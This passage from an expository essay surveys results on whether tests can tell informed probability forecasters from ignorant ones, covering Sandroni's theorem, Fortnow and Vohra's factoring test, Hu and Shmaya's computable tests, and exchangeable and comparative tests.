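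These forecasts are absurd, and a test that looked for dry days after forecasts of 100 per cent would expose them. But Alvaro Sandroni's 2003 theorem, which Dwork and colleagues describe, shows that every test has the same weakness if it meets two reasonable conditions. The test must give its verdict after a fixed number of days, and an informed forecaster, who announces the true probabilities, must pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are. For every such test, some randomized forecasting method passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every possible series of outcomes.

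A one-day test shows why. Let $\varepsilon$ be 5 per cent. The test must pass a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain whether or not it rains. If it failed that forecast under either outcome, an informed forecaster would fail at least half the time when the true probability is 50 per cent. So an ignorant forecaster can say "50 per cent" and be certain to pass.

For longer tests, Sandroni used a minimax argument like the one for calibration. A forecaster who knew the probabilities behind the outcomes could pass by announcing them. The minimax argument then implies that some random strategy passes without that knowledge. *Predictions as statements and decisions* similarly uses a minimax theorem to show that for any test of randomness there is a probability distribution that satisfies it.

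*Efficient Testing of Forecasts* (2007) points out that Sandroni's forecaster has to know the length of the test in advance. The forecaster must also know what the test is, but keeping it secret doesn't help the tester much. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and a random choice among tests that meet Sandroni's conditions also meets them.

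Calibration tests still identify poor forecasters who aren't trying to game them. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 per cent probability to favourable scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones that came true 12 per cent of the time.

### A test that only a factoring program can fool

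Sandroni's theorem shows that a successful strategy exists, but not that anyone could compute it in time. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, asked how much computation an ignorant forecaster needs.

Their first answer turns Dawid's sequence into a test. Laplace's rule gave the five outcomes in the table a combined probability of $1/60$. A tester can pass everybody unless those five outcomes occur, and then fail anyone who gave them less than 5 per cent. An informed forecaster fails only if something with a true probability below 5 per cent happens, so the test meets Sandroni's second condition. But a forecaster using Laplace's rule fails if the five outcomes occur, because $1/60$ is below 5 per cent. Fortnow and Vohra extend this to a single test that every forecaster within a given time limit eventually fails for some fixed series. The test needs polynomially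 more time than the forecasters.

Their second test is much faster than the forecasters it catches. It reads the outcomes as a coded message that contains a number $m$ followed by a list of factors:

1. If the list isn't the complete prime factorisation of $m$, with the largest prime first, the forecaster passes.
2. If it is, the tester multiplies the forecasts for the days that spelled out the factors. This gives the probability that the forecaster assigned to those factors once $m$ was known.
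3. If that probability is below $\varepsilon$, the forecaster fails.

Each number has only one correct list, so for each $m$ at most one message can make a forecaster fail. If an informed forecaster gave that message a probability below $\varepsilon$, that was the message's true probability. The total chance that an informed forecaster fails is therefore below $\varepsilon$.

To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must give the right factors a probability of at least about $\varepsilon$ for every $m$. Anyone could then factor a number by feeding it to the forecaster, drawing the remaining digits at random from its forecasts, and multiplying to check the result. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent, each attempt works at least one time in 20, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is at most about 0.6 per cent. So if factoring is hard, no ignorant forecaster that runs in a reasonable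 time can be sure of passing.

The tester only has to multiply numbers and check that the factors are prime, and both take polynomial time. If the tester pads the series with enough meaningless days, this work takes time proportional to the length of the series.

The evaluator from the factoring bets fails this test. Its forecast of one half for each of 1,024 digits gives the correct factor a probability of $2^{-1024}$. No efficient test that looks at one digit at a time finds a fault with those forecasts, but a tester who looks at the whole factor can check whether it divides the number, which a factor made from coin tosses almost never would.

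A third test uses a message that records an interactive proof. The forecaster fails if the proof is valid and the forecaster found the verifier's random choices suitably hard to predict but gave the prover's replies too low a probability. An ignorant forecaster can pass this test only if it can act as the prover, which means solving the hardest problems in PSPACE.

### When Nature has no secrets

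Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, proved a theorem that seems to show the opposite. They call a test complete if a forecaster who knows Nature's distribution passes with high probability. If Nature runs in polynomial time, then for every complete polynomial-time test, some polynomial-time forecaster who doesn't know the distribution can also pass with high probability.

Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test runs in polynomial time and passes any forecaster who announces the true probabilities. They describe a Nature that picks two large primes at random and publishes their product, followed by the primes themselves. A fast program can generate this data, but any forecaster that passes the test against this Nature can factor such products on average.

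If factoring these products is hard, the two results can both be true only if the theorem of Chung and colleagues excludes this Nature. Two assumptions would make them consistent:

- *Nature has no hidden memory.* Someone with Nature's program and the public record must be able to compute the probability of the next outcome in polynomial time. The Nature with random primes breaks this condition. Once the product is public, the remaining digits are fixed, but only Nature remembers the primes, and everyone else would have to factor.
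- *Nature uses one fixed program for series of every length.* If it could use a different program for each length, the program's text could contain the factors of one particular number. A fast forecaster that passed against every such Nature would be able to factor any number.

One could instead include the first assumption in the definition of completeness, so that a complete test would have to pass any fast forecaster who has Nature's program. The factoring test isn't complete under that definition, because it fails a forecaster who has the program but not the primes.

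| | Factoring test | Theorem of Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nature can sample outcomes quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Others can compute its probabilities quickly | No | Yes |
| An ignorant forecaster can pass quickly | Not if factoring is hard | Yes |

As in the bets, the secret matters because sampling the outcomes takes little time, but forecasting them from the public record takes a lot.

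Fortnow and Vohra concluded that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting methods, but this seems too optimistic. Hu and Shmaya note that for each calibration test, a polynomial-time strategy can fool it, and people use these tests in practice. To rule out ignorance, a tester has to look for questions like predicting the factors of a large number. Weather data doesn't normally provide such questions, so they are easier to find with a sealed box than in weather forecasting.

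### Endless tests and whole theories

Some tests can fail a forecaster on any day but never give a final pass. Popper thought scientific theories should be treated in much the same way. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that, when computation is unlimited, an ignorant forecaster can still avoid failing such a test if it uses only the forecasts for days that have occurred.

Hu and Shmaya showed that limits on computation reverse this result. They constructed a computable test that informed forecasters pass but that no ignorant forecaster with an ordinary computer can reliably pass, even with unlimited time. The test lists all programs and, for each one, builds a series of outcomes to which that program's forecasts give a very low probability. If that series occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it too little probability. The allowed chance of wrongly failing an informed forecaster halves with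 each program, so if it starts at 2.5 per cent, the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

Some programs on the list get stuck and never produce a forecast, and the tester can't always recognise them. The test therefore builds each series in the background and fails a forecaster only after the relevant series is finished. This delay also lets the test run in linear time.

An ignorant forecaster with a halting oracle can pass any computable test. If the test lasts a fixed number of days, an ordinary program can find a passing strategy by trying finitely many. If the test never ends, the first day's forecast must leave a passing strategy available for every later deadline. Hu and Shmaya check this with a halting oracle, using a computable version of König's lemma.

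If one of Dai's boxes is a genuine halting box, an ignorant weather forecaster could therefore use it to pass Hu and Shmaya's test with high probability, whatever the weather. If the box is fake, the forecaster and the box together are an ordinary program, so they would fail the test on some series of outcomes. But the weather would have to follow that series, and the failure could take longer to appear than anyone could wait.

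A tester can also strengthen a test by demanding a whole theory before the first day. The forecaster must then state the probability of every outcome after every possible history, including claims such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". The tester can use these claims even if tomorrow is dry. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of this kind. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises among theories, the test may reject the forecaster on some series of outcomes.

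Fortnow and Vohra object that such tests are impractical. Some take a finite but unlimited number of steps, and others rely on the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis. A bounded evaluator would also struggle to hand over a whole theory, since a table covering 100 days of rain or no rain has about $2^{100}$ entries. It could hand over its program instead, but the tester could then use the program to build Dawid's sequence against the evaluator.

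Testers can do better if they know something about Nature, for example that its process is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. De Finetti proved that every such process behaves like repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test for exchangeable processes that informed forecasters pass and ignorant ones cannot be sure of passing. A sealed box that gives fixed answers to questions drawn independently at random is one such process.

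Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, let the expert acquire more information. They argue that tests can then separate experts from pretenders, because only experts have knowledge to refine.

Testers can also compare two forecasters. If one announces the true probabilities, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the other will ever have given the outcomes so far 20 times as much probability as the first did. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that uses such a comparison to identify the informed forecaster. The tester needs no prior knowledge of Nature, but the test relies on one of the two being informed. If neither is, both can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

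### Which attacks need an uncomputable hypothesis?

Several of these attacks would work just as well against an evaluator with unlimited time. Dawid's tester only needs to see the forecast before setting the lamp. The adversarial offer pays more for whichever option the agent doesn't choose, so it depends on the agent's choice rather than on any fact that is hard to work out. Both attacks fail if the evaluator can randomise in private and the tester must commit first.

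A second group depends on a computation that the evaluator doesn't have time to finish. It includes the factoring bets and the factoring test, where an evaluator with unlimited time would find the factors. It also includes Program $A$, which exposed the proof-searching box, because that program halts after a finite search that is too long for anyone to run.

Only two attacks need something uncomputable. In the first, Dai's game against the universal prior, a being with a hypercomputer always chooses the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. The being needs a hypercomputer because the prior is uncomputable. An ordinary program can do the same thing against an evaluator that runs on a real computer. In the second, an ignorant forecaster passes every endless computable test.

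| Attack | What the attacker needs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the event against the forecast | A look at the forecast first | Random forecasts drawn in private |
| Selling tickets on secret factors | The factors | More computing time, or refusing to bet |
| Failing forecasters who can't factor | A series that contains the factors | More computing time |
| Contradicting the universal prior | A halting oracle | Nothing, if the prior must choose a bit |
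| Passing every endless computable test | A halting oracle | A tester with a halting oracle too |

The last entry follows from an extension of Hu and Shmaya's first theorem. If the tester and the forecaster can consult the same oracle, the tester can again build a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass.

A tester with a real halting oracle could also win bets about which programs halt, but a tester with a good enough fake could win just as much money. Each bet pays out only after someone settles it, either by running the program until it stops or by finding a proof that it never will. An ordinary computer with enough time could have found the same run or proof beforehand.
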